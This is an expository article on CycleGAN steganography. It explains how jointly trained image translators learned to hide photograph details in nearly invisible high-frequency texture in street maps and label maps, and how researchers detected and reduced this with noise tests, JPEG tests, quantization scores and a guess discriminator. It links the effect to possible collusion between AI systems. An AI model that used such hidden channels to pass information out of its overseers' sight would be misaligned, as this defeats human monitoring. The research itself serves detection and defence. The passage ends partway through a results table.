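# Hidden information channels in jointly trained image-translation networks

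## How paired image translators are trained

Image translation turns one kind of image into a corresponding image of another kind, such as a photograph into a painting or an aerial photograph into a street map. An influential method from 2017 trains two neural networks together, one for each direction, and tests them by translating an image into the other kind and back. The two networks can learn to pass each other information that people looking at the images do not notice. *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) described the best-known case, in which a system called CycleGAN stored details of aerial photographs inside street maps that looked plain. Nobody designed that code, so the case also bears on whether AI systems trained together could collude. How such a code can arise depends on what the training does and does not measure.

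### Training without matched examples

The most direct way to train a translator is with matched examples, such as a photograph of a place and the correct map of it. The network produces a map from the photograph, and the training program compares it with the correct map and adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to shrink the difference. Matched examples are often expensive, and they do not exist for some tasks, such as changing a horse in a photograph into a zebra.

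Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017) introduced CycleGAN in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*. It uses unpaired training, which needs only two separate collections of images, with no record of which image in one matches which in the other. "Paired" in this section's title refers to the two translators, not the training images. For the map task, Zhu and colleagues used 1,096 training images from Google Maps, each 256 pixels square, from in and around New York City.

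Each of those photographs does have a correct map. Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2019) used a version of the same data in *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs*, and they note that CycleGAN cannot use the correspondence. They chose matched data so that they could check the translations against the right answers afterwards.

### Four networks and two losses

X is the set of photographs and Y is the set of maps. CycleGAN has two generators, the networks that translate images. F translates a photograph x into a map F(x), and G translates a map y into a photograph G(y). (Zhu and colleagues use the letters F and G the other way round.) CycleGAN also has two discriminators, networks that learn to tell real images from generated ones. D_Y does this for maps and D_X for photographs.

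The idea of training a generator against a discriminator comes from Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, who compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. For F and D_Y, their adversarial loss is

$$L_{adv}(F, D_Y) = \mathbb{E}_{y}[\log D_Y(y)] + \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log(1 - D_Y(F(x)))]$$

Here $D_Y(y)$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the image y is a real map. The symbol $\mathbb{E}_y$ means the average over real maps, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ the average over photographs. Training adjusts D_Y to make the whole expression larger and F to make it smaller. Suppose D_Y gives every real map 0.9 and every generated map 0.1. Both terms then equal log 0.9, and the total is about −0.21. If D_Y cannot distinguish them and gives every image 0.5, the total falls to about −1.39. Goodfellow and colleagues proved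 that, when the networks have unlimited capacity and the discriminator is the best possible, this is the lowest value the generator can reach, and only when its images have exactly the same distribution as the real ones. G and D_X have a matching loss.

Zhu and colleagues kept this contest but replaced the logarithms with squared differences, which make training more stable. F's share of the loss is the average of $(D_Y(F(x)) - 1)^2$, which is small when D_Y scores generated maps close to 1. Their discriminators also score overlapping patches of 70 by 70 pixels instead of the whole image.

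D_Y never receives the photograph, so it can't penalise a convincing map of the wrong street, only one that doesn't look like a map. If F turned each photograph of Brooklyn into a plausible map of somewhere in Queens, and the outputs as a whole still resembled the collection of real maps, the adversarial loss would be as low as for a perfect translator. Zhu and colleagues point out that infinitely many mappings satisfy the adversarial loss equally well.

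They therefore added the cycle-consistency loss, a penalty on the difference between an image and its reconstruction after translation there and back:

$$L_{cyc}(F, G) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\|G(F(x)) - x\|_1 + \mathbb{E}_{y}\|F(G(y)) - y\|_1$$

The bars with the subscript 1 denote the sum of the absolute differences across all pixels and colour channels. The first term covers translation from photograph to map and back, and the second covers translation from map to photograph and back. The idea is modelled on language translation, where a sentence translated from English into French and back should match the original.

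The full objective adds the pieces together:

$$L = L_{adv}(F, D_Y) + L_{adv}(G, D_X) + \lambda L_{cyc}(F, G)$$

The number λ sets the weight of reconstruction errors relative to the penalty for unrealistic images, and Zhu and colleagues used 10. The same formula still appears in *Paired and Unpaired Image to Image Translation using Generative Adversarial Networks* (2025). According to the survey *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025), the cycle-consistency loss prompted several later methods for translating without matched examples.

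### One photograph through a training step

Given a photograph x of a house with a red roof and two trees, F produces a map, $\hat{y} = F(x)$, and D_Y scores that map for realism. G then turns the map back into a photograph, $\hat{x} = G(\hat{y})$. G has no access to x, so it must rebuild the photograph from the pixels of $\hat{y}$ and what its weights encode about photographs in general.

The program compares $\hat{x}$ with x. *CycleGAN*, a tutorial for the machine-learning library TensorFlow, scales pixel values to between −1 and 1 and averages the differences instead of adding them up. If the average difference on that scale is 0.02 (about two and a half levels on the 0 to 255 scale), the reconstruction error adds 0.2 to the loss when λ is 10. In the same step, the program also translates a real map in the opposite direction, through G and then F.

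Next comes the correction. For every weight, the program computes a gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose a little, and it moves the weight in the direction that lowers the loss. Write e for the reconstruction error $\|\hat{x} - x\|_1$, and $\theta_F$ and $\theta_G$ for the weights of the two generators. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial e}{\partial \theta_G} = \frac{\partial e}{\partial \hat{x}} \cdot \frac{\partial G(\hat{y})}{\partial \theta_G}$$

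$$\frac{\partial e}{\partial \theta_F} = \frac{\partial e}{\partial \hat{x}} \cdot \frac{\partial G(\hat{y})}{\partial \hat{y}} \cdot \frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial \theta_F}$$

The first line describes ordinary learning, in which G gets better at rebuilding photographs from the maps it receives. The second line shows how the error passes back through G and the map into F. Its middle factor, $\partial G(\hat{y}) / \partial \hat{y}$, measures how each pixel of the reconstruction would respond to a small change in each pixel of the map. If a faint change in one corner of the map would help G reproduce the red of a roof more accurately, the gradient pushes F's weights towards making that change. Meanwhile, G learns from the same error to make better use of whatever F supplies.

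Programs differ in how they update the generators. TensorFlow's version adds the same cycle-consistency loss to each generator's total and differentiates each total separately. A copy of the PyTorch code on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, *cycle gan model*, sums all the generator losses and updates both generators in a single pass, with the discriminators' weights held fixed. It then updates the discriminators on real and generated images, blocking gradients from flowing back into the generators. Some of the generated images come from a store of earlier outputs (Zhu and colleagues kept 50), which reduces oscillation between the competing networks.

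The step tests the translated map $\hat{y}$ directly, by whether D_Y classifies it as real, and indirectly, by whether G can rebuild the photograph from it. No part of the step compares $\hat{y}$ with the correct map of the house. D_X is applied only to real photographs and those that G makes from real maps, not to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$.

### What the designers hoped for

Zhu and colleagues justified the cycle-consistency loss as a way to narrow the range of mappings that training could settle on. It does not narrow the range to one, since a scrambled translation can also be reversible. Chu and colleagues spelled out the larger hope that the generated image would carry the information about its source "semantically", in its visible elements. A road in the photograph would appear as a road on the map and a park as a green area, and G would rebuild the scene from those. Bashkirova and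 colleagues describe the purpose similarly, as preserving the shapes and positions of objects and the overall layout.

Zhu and colleagues also observed that F followed by G is a kind of autoencoder, a network that converts an image into an intermediate code and then rebuilds the image from that code. Ordinarily, the code has to contain what the second half of the network needs, but it doesn't have to be readable by people. In CycleGAN, the adversarial loss requires the code to look like a map, though nothing in the objective requires G to use the features a person sees.

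### Two photographs, one map

The hope is harder to fulfil when the correct translation discards detail. Suppose two photographs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, show the same house from the same position and differ only in the colour of the roof, which is red in the first and grey in the second. Street maps do not show roof colour, so both photographs have the same correct map, $m$. This sort of translation is many-to-one, meaning that many source images correctly map to the same target image.

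Suppose F is faithful and produces exactly m in both cases. G then receives the same input twice and gives the same output, G(m), which cannot match both photographs. The size of the shortfall follows from the triangle inequality:

$$\|G(m) - x_1\|_1 + \|G(m) - x_2\|_1 \geq \|x_1 - x_2\|_1$$

Suppose the roof covers 1,000 pixels, and its red, green and blue values, on a scale of 0 to 1, are (0.7, 0.2, 0.2) in one photograph and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) in the other. The photographs differ by 0.8 at each roof pixel and by 800 in total, so the two reconstruction errors average at least 400 however well G is trained. A version of G that randomly made the roof red half the time and grey the other half would do no better, because its error would be 0 on half its attempts and 800 on the rest, which also averages 400.

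Now suppose both reconstructions are perfect. Then $G(F(x_1))$ and $G(F(x_2))$ differ, so $F(x_1)$ and $F(x_2)$ must differ, and at least one of them is not $m$. More training or a larger network therefore cannot make both maps faithful and both reconstructions perfect.

Starting from a map does not cause this problem. G can add any plausible roof colour, and F can discard it when translating back to a map. The conflict arises only when a more detailed image has to be reconstructed from a less detailed one.

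Several groups trace the fault to the assumption that each image in one domain corresponds to exactly one in the other. Zhu and colleagues made this assumption when they wrote that the two generators should be inverses of each other and that both mappings should be bijections, or one-to-one correspondences. *Augmented CycleGAN* (2018) objects that most relationships between kinds of image are many-to-many. *An Asymmetric Cycle-Consistency Loss for Dealing with Many-to-One Mappings in Image Translation* (2020), a study of magnetic resonance scans of the thigh, argues that in the many-to-one case the loss forces F to leave unwanted remnants of the source in its output so that G can rebuild the source. Chu and colleagues argue that if photographs have more entropy (a measure of how much variety a collection contains) than maps, a one-to-one translation between them may be impossible to learn.

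The objective is a sum, so training can increase one term if that lowers another by more. F could mark roof colour visibly by drawing red-roofed houses in pink, but D_Y could learn that real maps contain no pink houses. F could leave out roof colour, which would increase the reconstruction error. Or F could encode roof colour in differences between maps that are too small for D_Y to penalise but large enough for G to detect, which lowers the cycle-consistency loss while barely reducing realism. Chu and colleagues found that CycleGAN's training had produced this third result.

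### Terms for describing a hidden signal

Steganography means hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary, such as a letter whose first characters spell out a second text. When applied to neural networks, the word describes where the information is stored and does not imply any intent to deceive.

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, often imperceptibly, to make a network produce a wrong output or one the attacker chose. A standard way to make one is to hold the network's weights fixed and follow the gradient with respect to the input pixels. For an attack on G, that calculation uses the same factor, $\partial G(\hat{y}) / \partial \hat{y}$, that passes the reconstruction error back to F during training.

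The amplitude of a signal in an image is how far it shifts pixel values. An amplitude is hard to interpret without the pixel scale, because a shift of 5 levels on a scale of 0 to 255 is about 0.02 on a scale of 0 to 1 and about 0.04 on a scale of −1 to 1.

Spatial frequency is how rapidly brightness or colour varies across an image. A sky that fades from blue to white has low spatial frequency, while a checkerboard that alternates at every pixel has the highest that a digital image can hold. Blurring removes the high frequencies first, so a blurred map loses its finest pixel-to-pixel variation but still shows its parks and main roads.

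## The 2017 discovery in aerial photographs and street maps

When Zhu and colleagues introduced CycleGAN, they noticed that its reconstructions were often close to the original images, on both training and test images. This held "even in cases where one domain represents significantly more diverse information", such as maps and aerial photographs. They reported this in two sentences and did not ask how it was possible. A correct map does not show whether a roof is red or grey, so the generated maps had to contain information that correct maps do not.

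Chu and colleagues looked for this kind of hidden channel and reported their results in a short paper for "Machine Deception", a workshop at NIPS 2017, a large machine-learning conference. Nearly all of their evidence comes from one dataset. In their experiments, the sending generator, F, turns photographs into maps. These maps carry a hidden signal, meaning information that the receiving generator, G, uses to rebuild the photograph but that a person looking at the map does not notice.

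### Dots on a white roof

Chu and colleagues trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps for 500 epochs, or passes through the data. The image counts are consistent with the Google Maps dataset that Zhu and colleagues had used, although that group trained for only 200 epochs. The longer training gave the two generators more time to learn a code, but it probably did not create the effect, since Zhu and colleagues had already obtained close reconstructions.

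They then gave F a photograph that was not in its training data. One building in the photograph has a white roof with black dots. On F's map, the same area is plain grey. When G turned the map back into a photograph, the dots reappeared in their original places.

G could in principle have memorised its training photographs and reproduced the right one from the street layout, but this photograph was not among them. A network that has learned what roofs usually look like might draw plausible dots, but it could not put them in the right positions. G receives only the map, so the map must have contained the positions. The paper reports the same effect for nearly every photograph tried, and for CycleGAN models trained on other datasets, but gives no counts for either.

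To find where the information might be, Chu and colleagues increased the contrast of a real map and a generated one. They used adaptive histogram equalisation, which stretches the contrast separately in each small neighbourhood, making differences of a few intensity levels visible. In the generated map, regions that had looked empty were full of fine texture.

Texture alone would not prove much, because networks that enlarge images internally, as these generators do, often leave faint repeating patterns that carry no information. The dots show that there is a signal, which could be in the texture visible in the enhanced map, but confirming this requires disturbing the texture and checking whether the reconstruction gets worse.

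The claim that the signal is nearly imperceptible also rests on looking at the pictures, since the paper includes no test with viewers. The closest evidence is a study that Zhu and colleagues ran with their own networks. They showed people pairs of maps, one real and one generated, and asked which was real, with 25 participants for each method. Participants chose CycleGAN's map as real in 23.2% of trials (plus or minus 3.4 points), where a perfect imitation would score 50%. People could usually identify the generated map, but the study does not establish what gave it away, which could have been a visible error such as a misshapen road.

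### Adding noise to the map

The next experiment damaged the map on purpose. Chu and colleagues added random noise z to F's output, passed the result to G and measured how much the reconstruction changed on average. In the notation used so far, their sensitivity measure can be written as

$$V = \mathbb{E}_{x,z}\,\|G(F(x) + z) - G(F(x))\|_1$$

They varied the noise's standard deviation σ, which sets how far it typically shifts a pixel value, and its spatial correlation ℓ, which sets how similar the shifts at neighbouring pixels are. When ℓ is zero, each pixel shifts independently and the noise looks like fine grain. With a larger ℓ, the shifts vary smoothly and form soft blotches. Grain and blotches can have the same standard deviation but entirely different spatial frequencies, so varying ℓ reveals which frequencies G responds to.

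V nearly reached its maximum at a σ of only 3/256 on a scale of 0 to 1, or about three levels on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Stronger noise increased it only slightly. So a change to the map that a viewer would barely notice heavily altered the reconstruction.

Correlation had the opposite effect. V fell to its minimum once ℓ reached about 2 pixels, so blotches hardly changed G's output, while fine grain changed it a great deal. Chu and colleagues concluded that the hidden signal has a high spatial frequency, meaning that F stores it in the differences between neighboring pixels.

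Saving the map as a JPEG file also destroyed the reconstruction. JPEG compression divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of slow and fast waves, and rounds the fast waves most coarsely because people hardly miss them. The roads and parks survive this, so if G had been rebuilding the photograph from them, as the designers hoped, compression would have done little damage. This may be the clearest evidence in the paper that G relied on something else. Anyone with a trained pair of generators can repeat the test by saving the map as a JPEG and feeding it back in.

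V is limited evidence, though, because it measures how G responds to a disturbance, and a network can be sensitive to fine grain even where F has encoded nothing. It is also an average over all pixels, so a value near the maximum does not show which details of the photograph survived. V, the JPEG test and the enhanced maps together give good reason to infer that the signal is faint and fine-grained, but the experiment did not isolate the signal and measure its spectrum.

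Later work has mostly agreed that CycleGAN's hidden signal is high-frequency. *Focus on Content not Noise* (2023), which concerns images of cell nuclei, describes the signal this way and removes it by setting the image's high-frequency components to zero. *Your Secrets Are Showing* (2026) found a similar pattern in networks built to hide one picture inside another. It analysed 83,050 images produced by these networks, 7,550 from each, and found that most of the networks favoured middle and high frequencies. Their training has much in common with CycleGAN's, because the output must pass for an ordinary image and another network must still recover the hidden content from it. The presence of middle frequencies is a reason not to assume that every such signal is at the finest scale.

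### Two trees

Chu and colleagues next asked how F represents a particular object. They edited a photograph x to add a tree in one place, and separately to add a tree in another place. They also made a version with both trees. Call the three edited photographs $x_A$, $x_B$ and $x_{AB}$. Subtracting the original map from each new map leaves the change that each edit caused:

$$\Delta_A = F(x_A) - F(x), \qquad \Delta_B = F(x_B) - F(x), \qquad \Delta_{AB} = F(x_{AB}) - F(x)$$

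The changes added up almost exactly, so that $\Delta_{AB} \approx \Delta_A + \Delta_B$.

The presence of one tree barely affected how F encoded the other, even though the changes extended far beyond the neighbourhood of each tree. This independence would be unremarkable if F had recorded each tree only in the pixels where it stood, since the two marks would then be separate.

The standard generator design makes such spreading possible. In the version that Zhu and colleagues used for images 256 pixels wide, the first layers shrink the image to a quarter of its width. Nine blocks follow, each with two layers in which every value depends on a 3 by 3 neighbourhood in the previous layer. Each step between neighbouring values now spans four original pixels, so these 18 layers extend the network's reach by 72 pixels in every direction. The remaining layers bring the total to roughly 80 pixels, nearly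 a third of the image's width. The network also rescales its internal values using their mean and standard deviation over the whole image, so every pixel has some influence on every other. If Chu and colleagues used the same design, a tree in one corner of the photograph could affect the map almost anywhere.

The last part of the experiment added the pattern for a tree from one photograph's map to the map of a different photograph. G did not always draw a tree there, so the pattern's meaning depends on the rest of the map. No single texture stands for a tree the way a green patch stands for a park. Near a given photograph, F behaves almost like a linear function, in which effects add, but that function differs between photographs.

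This evidence comes from a few example edits. The paper gives no figure for how often a transplanted pattern fails or how well additivity holds for larger edits, such as replacing a whole block of houses.

The experiment affects how one should describe the dots on the roof. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of surprising behaviour by AI systems, that the model had stored the dot pattern in the noise of the grey patch itself. It may have stored part of the pattern there, but if F encodes dots as it encodes trees, some of the information about that roof was probably elsewhere on the map.

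### A crafted map for any photograph

The experiments so far used maps that F had made. Chu and colleagues also made maps without F. They chose a target photograph $x^*$ and an unrelated starting map $y_0$, held G's weights fixed and adjusted the pixels of the map step by step until G produced the target:

$$y^* = \arg\min_{y} \|G(y) - x^*\|$$

The finished map $y^*$ looked the same as the starting map $y_0$, but G turned it into the chosen aerial photograph, even if that photograph showed an unrelated neighbourhood. This makes $y^*$ an adversarial example for G. The method worked from almost any starting map.

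For each photograph $x$, CycleGAN's training minimises $\|G(F(x)) - x\|_1$, which has almost the same form as the attack's objective. The attack searches over the pixels of one map to make G produce one photograph, while training searches over F's weights so that F can produce a suitable map for any photograph in a single pass. Chu and colleagues therefore describe the training as a continual adversarial attack on G, with F learning to generate the adversarial maps.

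Gradient descent can find such maps pixel by pixel, so they exist and G responds to them. We can only infer that F's training arrives at the same kind of map, although "CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography" treats this as nearly certain. The roof dots strongly support the inference, because F's maps clearly make G produce details that are not visible in the maps.

The analogy with an attack is imperfect because CycleGAN's training also changes G, whereas an ordinary attack leaves the target network fixed. To help a network withstand attacks, engineers train it on attacked inputs together with the correct answers, so that it learns to ignore the disturbance. CycleGAN's training has the opposite effect, because the loss falls when G uses the faint pattern from F to reproduce the original photograph.

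Chu and colleagues looked for this effect by repeating the attack at different stages of training. As training went on, a smaller change from $y_0$ to $y^*$ was enough to produce a convincing result. They interpreted this to mean that training made G steadily easier to steer, which helped the attack.

Some growth in sensitivity follows from the use of a faint signal at all, which the roof example makes clear. (The following arithmetic is not in the paper.) The red roof and the grey roof differed by 800 in total, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. Suppose F marks the difference by shifting each of the three colour values by one level out of 255 at each of the 1,000 roof pixels. The two maps then differ by 3,000/255, or about 11.8. If G reconstructs both photographs perfectly, it must magnify the difference:

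$$\frac{\|G(F(x_1)) - G(F(x_2))\|_1}{\|F(x_1) - F(x_2)\|_1} = \frac{800}{11.8} \approx 68$$

A fainter signal would have to be magnified more. A network that magnifies some small changes 68 times is also likely to react strongly to small changes from other sources, including random grain and an attacker's adjustments. This sensitivity would explain both the high values of V and the success of the crafted maps.

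The shrinking perturbation does not establish how much of that sensitivity comes from joint training. Any network that turns plain maps into detailed photographs must generate much fine detail from little input, and it might become more sensitive as it gets better at this, even if no other network were hiding information in its input. Training a second G without the cycle-consistency loss and attacking it at the same stages would test this, but the paper has no such comparison. It does cite earlier attacks on variational autoencoders, networks that compress images into a code and rebuild them. Those attacks required noticeable changes to the input, which suggests that CycleGAN is unusually easy to attack, but the networks differ in too many ways to attribute the difference to G's training alongside F.

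The two generators "cooperate" only in the sense that both follow the gradient of the same reconstruction error, which does not require either one to represent the other.

*SMAPGAN* (2020), a later method for making styled maps from aerial photographs, offers some indirect support. It reports that the cycle-consistency loss led its models to hide noise in the maps, which interfered with the shapes a map is supposed to show. The remedy was to train both generators on this loss for some epochs, which speeds up early training, and then freeze the weights of F, the first generator in the cycle. G can then keep learning from the reconstruction error, but the error no longer affects F's output.

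Chu and colleagues warned, based on the crafted maps, that someone who can alter the input slightly can make the second generator output an image of their choice. They recommended changing the loss before using such a system for anything serious, and suggested giving the map an extra image channel in which F could store the information openly.

### How much a plain map could hold

Accounts of the discovery differ on how much of the photograph the network F hides in the map. Dharna and colleagues write of "a full-resolution blueprint" inside the map. According to the abstract on Google's research site, CycleGAN hides "at least some information" about its input. The more modest wording is closer to the evidence. Chu and colleagues showed that particular details reappeared in the reconstructions, which looked nearly identical to the originals, but they did not measure how much information was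 hidden.

An idealised calculation, not taken from these works, shows roughly how much data the map could hide. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 256 × 256 × 3 = 196,608 values. If F stored one bit in each value, for instance by making it even or odd, the map could hold 196,608 bits, or 24 KiB (a KiB is 1,024 bytes). No value would need to change by more than one level out of 255. The uncompressed photograph takes up 192 KiB, eight times as much, so this scheme could not hold a complete copy, but it could hold a compressed version with a good deal of detail.

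Now add noise to the map. The most information that can pass reliably through a channel with Gaussian noise, the familiar bell-shaped kind, is known exactly. If P is the average squared size of the signal and σ² is the variance of the noise, the limit per value is

$$C = \frac{1}{2}\log_2\left(1 + \frac{P}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Channels with input constraints. Gaussian channels* proves the formula and explains it geometrically. The explanation treats the n values of the map as a single point in n-dimensional space. Noise moves the point by about $\sqrt{n\sigma^2}$, so a receiver can tell two messages apart only if the regions around their points do not overlap. All the noisy points lie within a ball of radius about $\sqrt{n(P + \sigma^2)}$. Dividing the volume of the large ball by the volume of one small region gives about $(1 + P/\sigma^2)^{n/2}$ distinguishable messages.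 Taking the base-2 logarithm and dividing by n gives C in bits, the form used in *Finite Blocklength Analysis of Energy Harvesting Channels* (2016).

If the signal has a typical size of one intensity level and the noise has a standard deviation of three, both on the scale of 0 to 255, then P is 1 and σ² is 9. V neared its maximum at about this noise level. The limit is then ½ log₂(1 + 1/9), or about 0.076 bits per value, which is about 14,900 bits, or 1.8 KiB, over the whole image. The table repeats the calculation for other noise levels with the same signal size.

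| Standard deviation of the noise (scale 0 to 255) | Limit per value | Limit for the whole map |
|---|---|---|
| 1 level | 0.5 bits | 12 KiB |
| 3 levels | 0.076 bits | 1.8 KiB |
| 6 levels | 0.020 bits | 486 bytes |
| 10 levels | 0.0072 bits | 176 bytes |

Once the noise is clearly stronger than the signal, doubling the noise cuts the limit to about a quarter, but the limit never reaches zero. Even 1.8 KiB could record the positions of more than 900 dots in a 256 by 256 image, since each position takes 16 bits.

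This is consistent with the experiment, in which the same amount of noise badly damaged the reconstruction, because the formula gives the limit for the best possible code, designed for the noise in question. F and G had trained together on clean maps, where nothing rewarded them for repeating the information or spreading it out to survive interference, so one would expect their code to break as soon as noise appeared. The experiment does not show how well the generators would adapt if the noise were present from the start.

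The figures assume a signal of one level, because Chu and colleagues do not report how large F's signal was. If F raised it to three levels, the limit under three levels of noise would return to 12 KiB, though D_Y might then learn to penalise the texture. Trained networks will also fall short of an ideal code. The estimate uses Gaussian noise, which is the most damaging kind for a given variance, according to MIT OpenCourseWare, so any other independent noise of the same strength would leave room for at least as much information.

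The 24 KiB figure is also not an upper limit on what F can pass to G during training. F outputs its map as decimal numbers without first rounding them to 256 levels, so a single value can carry more than one bit. The generators also have ample internal capacity. At their narrowest width, the networks of Zhu and colleagues hold 64 × 64 × 256 values, more than a million and over five times as many as the image contains. The map is the main bottleneck between the photograph and its reconstruction, and its use is limited mainly by the requirement that it look like a map.

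Later results in face editing fit the prediction about noise. *High-Fidelity and Arbitrary Face Editing* (2021) describes altering the intermediate image during training to try to stop a cycle-consistent network from hiding information. Flipping, rotating or rescaling the image, or changing its colours, did not prevent the hiding. Adding random noise helped somewhat, but the edited faces still lacked fine detail.

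## Measuring hidden information in street scenes and label maps

In an example from Bashkirova and colleagues (2019), CycleGAN translated a frame from the video game Grand Theft Auto V into a label map, an image in which each colour stands for a class of object. It labelled a car partly as building (grey) and partly as tree (green), yet the receiving generator rebuilt the car perfectly from that map. This is a worse failure than the dots on the roof, because a street map that omits roof colours is still correct, while this label map was wrong and the reconstruction did not reveal the mistake. The reconstruction error was so small that it did little to correct F's labels during training.

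Bashkirova and colleagues call this a self-adversarial attack, because the model feeds its own second generator a specially perturbed image. Chu and colleagues had demonstrated the effect mostly with single examples from one dataset. In a 2019 NeurIPS paper, Bashkirova and colleagues tried to measure it across three datasets and three translation systems, and to remove it through training.

The main dataset has 10,000 daytime frames from the game, 7,500 for training and 2,500 for testing. Each frame has a correct label map, which was used only for scoring. X is now the set of frames and Y the set of label maps, so F turns a frame into a label map and G turns a label map into a frame.

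Besides CycleGAN, Bashkirova and colleagues tested UNIT, which converts images from both domains into one shared internal code, and MUNIT, which divides that code into content common to both domains and style specific to one. The original MUNIT has no explicit cycle-consistency loss, but they added one because it improved the translations. They don't report hiding scores for MUNIT without the loss, and those scores would have helped show whether the loss causes the hiding.

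### Rounding a map to its legal colours

Nobody can cleanly separate the hidden signal from the map that carries it, so Bashkirova and colleagues looked for an indirect measure. Label maps allow one because real ones contain only a short list of colours, one for each class. A colour slightly different from those on the list has no meaning as a label, but it may carry information that G uses.

The test therefore replaces the colour of every pixel in F's map with the nearest colour on the list. Suppose the colour for buildings is (70, 70, 70) on a scale of 0 to 255, and F gives two neighbouring pixels the values (72, 69, 70) and (70, 71, 68). Both become (70, 70, 70). A viewer would hardly notice the change, but it removes any information in the small offsets.

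G then reconstructs the frame twice, once from F's original map and once from the rounded one. Write $Q$ for the rounding step. The score, which Bashkirova and colleagues call quantized reconstruction honesty, is the average difference between the two reconstruction errors over N test images:

$$H = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\|G(Q(F(x_i))) - x_i\| - \|G(F(x_i)) - x_i\|\Big)$$

(The printed formula has the paired image from the other domain where $x_i$ stands here. That looks like a slip, since their text describes reconstruction errors.)

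A high score means less honesty, so "honesty gap" is a clearer name for H. If G works only from the labels, rounding barely changes its error and H is close to zero. The error rises if G depends on the offsets, because rounding removes them. In the car example, a G that used only the labels would turn the patches of building and tree into a piece of wall and some leaves.

### Measuring sensitivity to noise

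The other measure adapts V, which Chu and colleagues used to test how far noise in the map moves the reconstruction. It uses Gaussian noise and the mean squared error (MSE) over the pixels:

$$S(\sigma) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{MSE}\big(G(F(x_i) + z_i),\; G(F(x_i))\big)$$

Bashkirova and colleagues summarized each system by the area under the curve of S between σ = 0 and σ = 0.2. They equate a σ of 0.08 with about 10 intensity levels out of 256, which implies a pixel scale of −1 to 1 and makes a σ of 0.2 about 25 levels. They averaged over 500 images for the game frames and the street maps.

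The shape of the curve also suggests that the noise destroyed a faint signal. For small noise, G is almost linear, so the size of the disturbance in its output should grow in proportion to σ (and its square in proportion to σ²). When CycleGAN translated frames into label maps and back, the error instead rose steeply and levelled off at a σ of about 0.08, as one would expect if none of the signal was left by then.

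In the opposite cycle, from label map to frame and back, the errors of CycleGAN and MUNIT grew roughly in proportion to the noise. A frame can show every label visibly, so there is little need for hidden information in this direction. The contrast supports the interpretation that sensitivity to noise indicates hidden information, although each direction uses a different generator for reconstruction. UNIT complicates this interpretation because it was highly sensitive in both directions. Either UNIT hides information even when this is unnecessary, or sensitivity can have other causes.

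### Adding noise between the generators

Both of the remedies in the paper change the training. The simpler one adds fresh random noise z to F's map before G receives it, and leaves the rest of the training step as it was:

$$L_{cyc}^{noisy} = \mathbb{E}_{x,z}\,\|G(F(x) + z) - x\|_1$$

If F stores the colour of a car in shifts of a few levels and the noise is about as large, G can't recover the colour reliably, so storing it this way no longer lowers the loss. The discriminator might penalise larger shifts. Visible labels survive the noise, so using them lowers the loss more.

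Another way to see the effect is to expand the loss for small noise. The expansion is simplest with a squared error and with G treated as linear near the map $\hat{y} = F(x)$:

$$\mathbb{E}_z\,\|G(\hat{y} + z) - x\|_2^2 \approx \|G(\hat{y}) - x\|_2^2 + \sigma^2 \left\|\frac{\partial G(\hat{y})}{\partial \hat{y}}\right\|_F^2$$

The last norm sums the squares of all the derivatives of G's output with respect to the map's pixels. Training with noise therefore penalises G for magnifying small differences, which it must do to use a faint code. CycleGAN's actual loss uses absolute differences, so the formula is only a guide. Bashkirova and colleagues also write that noise penalises large gradients, and they add that it helps prevent overfitting. Noise could therefore improve even a translator that hides nothing, which matters when interpreting the results.

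They used noise with a σ of 0.06, or about 8 levels out of 255, for the game frames and the street maps. They chose the smallest value at which reconstructions lost details that the translation should discard, such as road texture. That is a sensible way to set up a remedy, but it means they tuned the noise until the visible signs of hiding disappeared.

As the capacity calculation for the aerial maps showed, noise of this strength still allows a weaker or more repetitive code. The noise's effectiveness depends on whether the networks learn such a code.

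### A discriminator that compares two images

The ordinary discriminator judges one image at a time and never sees a real and a generated image of the same scene. Bashkirova and colleagues added a "guess" discriminator that does. It receives a frame x and its reconstruction $\hat{x} = G(F(x))$ side by side, in random order, and estimates the probability that the first image is the fake one. Its loss is

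$$L_{guess} = \begin{cases} D_{guess}(x, \hat{x}) & \text{with probability } 0.5 \\ 1 - D_{guess}(\hat{x}, x) & \text{with probability } 0.5 \end{cases}$$

The loss is zero when the discriminator is always right and confident. The discriminator trains to minimize the loss, and the generators train to maximize it. The random order prevents the discriminator from scoring well by always choosing the same position.

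This should discourage hiding even though the pair does not include the intermediate map. The argument is that a generator cannot distinguish real inputs from generated ones. If G normally adds a faint texture to its frames, it will also add the texture to reconstructions. The real frame shows the same content without the texture, so the comparison exposes it. For F, the more informative pair is a real label map y and its reconstruction $F(G(y))$, because F's texture would stand out against the flat colours of the original. The formula covers one domain, but the same loss can apply to the other.

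The guess discriminator may also help less directly. The cycle-consistency loss penalises every departure from the original frame, such as a blue car where the original was red. The guess discriminator is trained only to identify which image is fake, and if both cars look equally real, the difference in colour does not help it. It therefore allows G to generate plausible new detail, provided that the weight on the cycle-consistency loss is low enough for this to reduce the total loss. Bashkirova and colleagues did lower that weight when they used the guess discriminator.

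### Results on game frames and street maps

The table gives the main scores for the game frames and for the Google Maps dataset, where X is again the set of aerial photographs. Accuracy is the share of each class's pixels that the translated map labels correctly, averaged over the classes. The supervised comparison is pix2pix, which trains on matched pairs. The "both" row, which combines noise with the guess discriminator, is in the published paper but not in the earlier preprint.

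| System | Honesty gap, game | Sensitivity, game | Accuracy, game | Honesty gap, Google | Sensitivity, Google | Accuracy, Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 27.4 | 447 | 0.226 | 21.8 | 251 | 0.233 |
| CycleGAN with noise | 9.2 | 94 | 0.240 | 12.3 | 222 | 0.242 |
| CycleGAN with guess loss | 11.4 | 213 | 0.237 | 7.5 | 235 | 0.241 |
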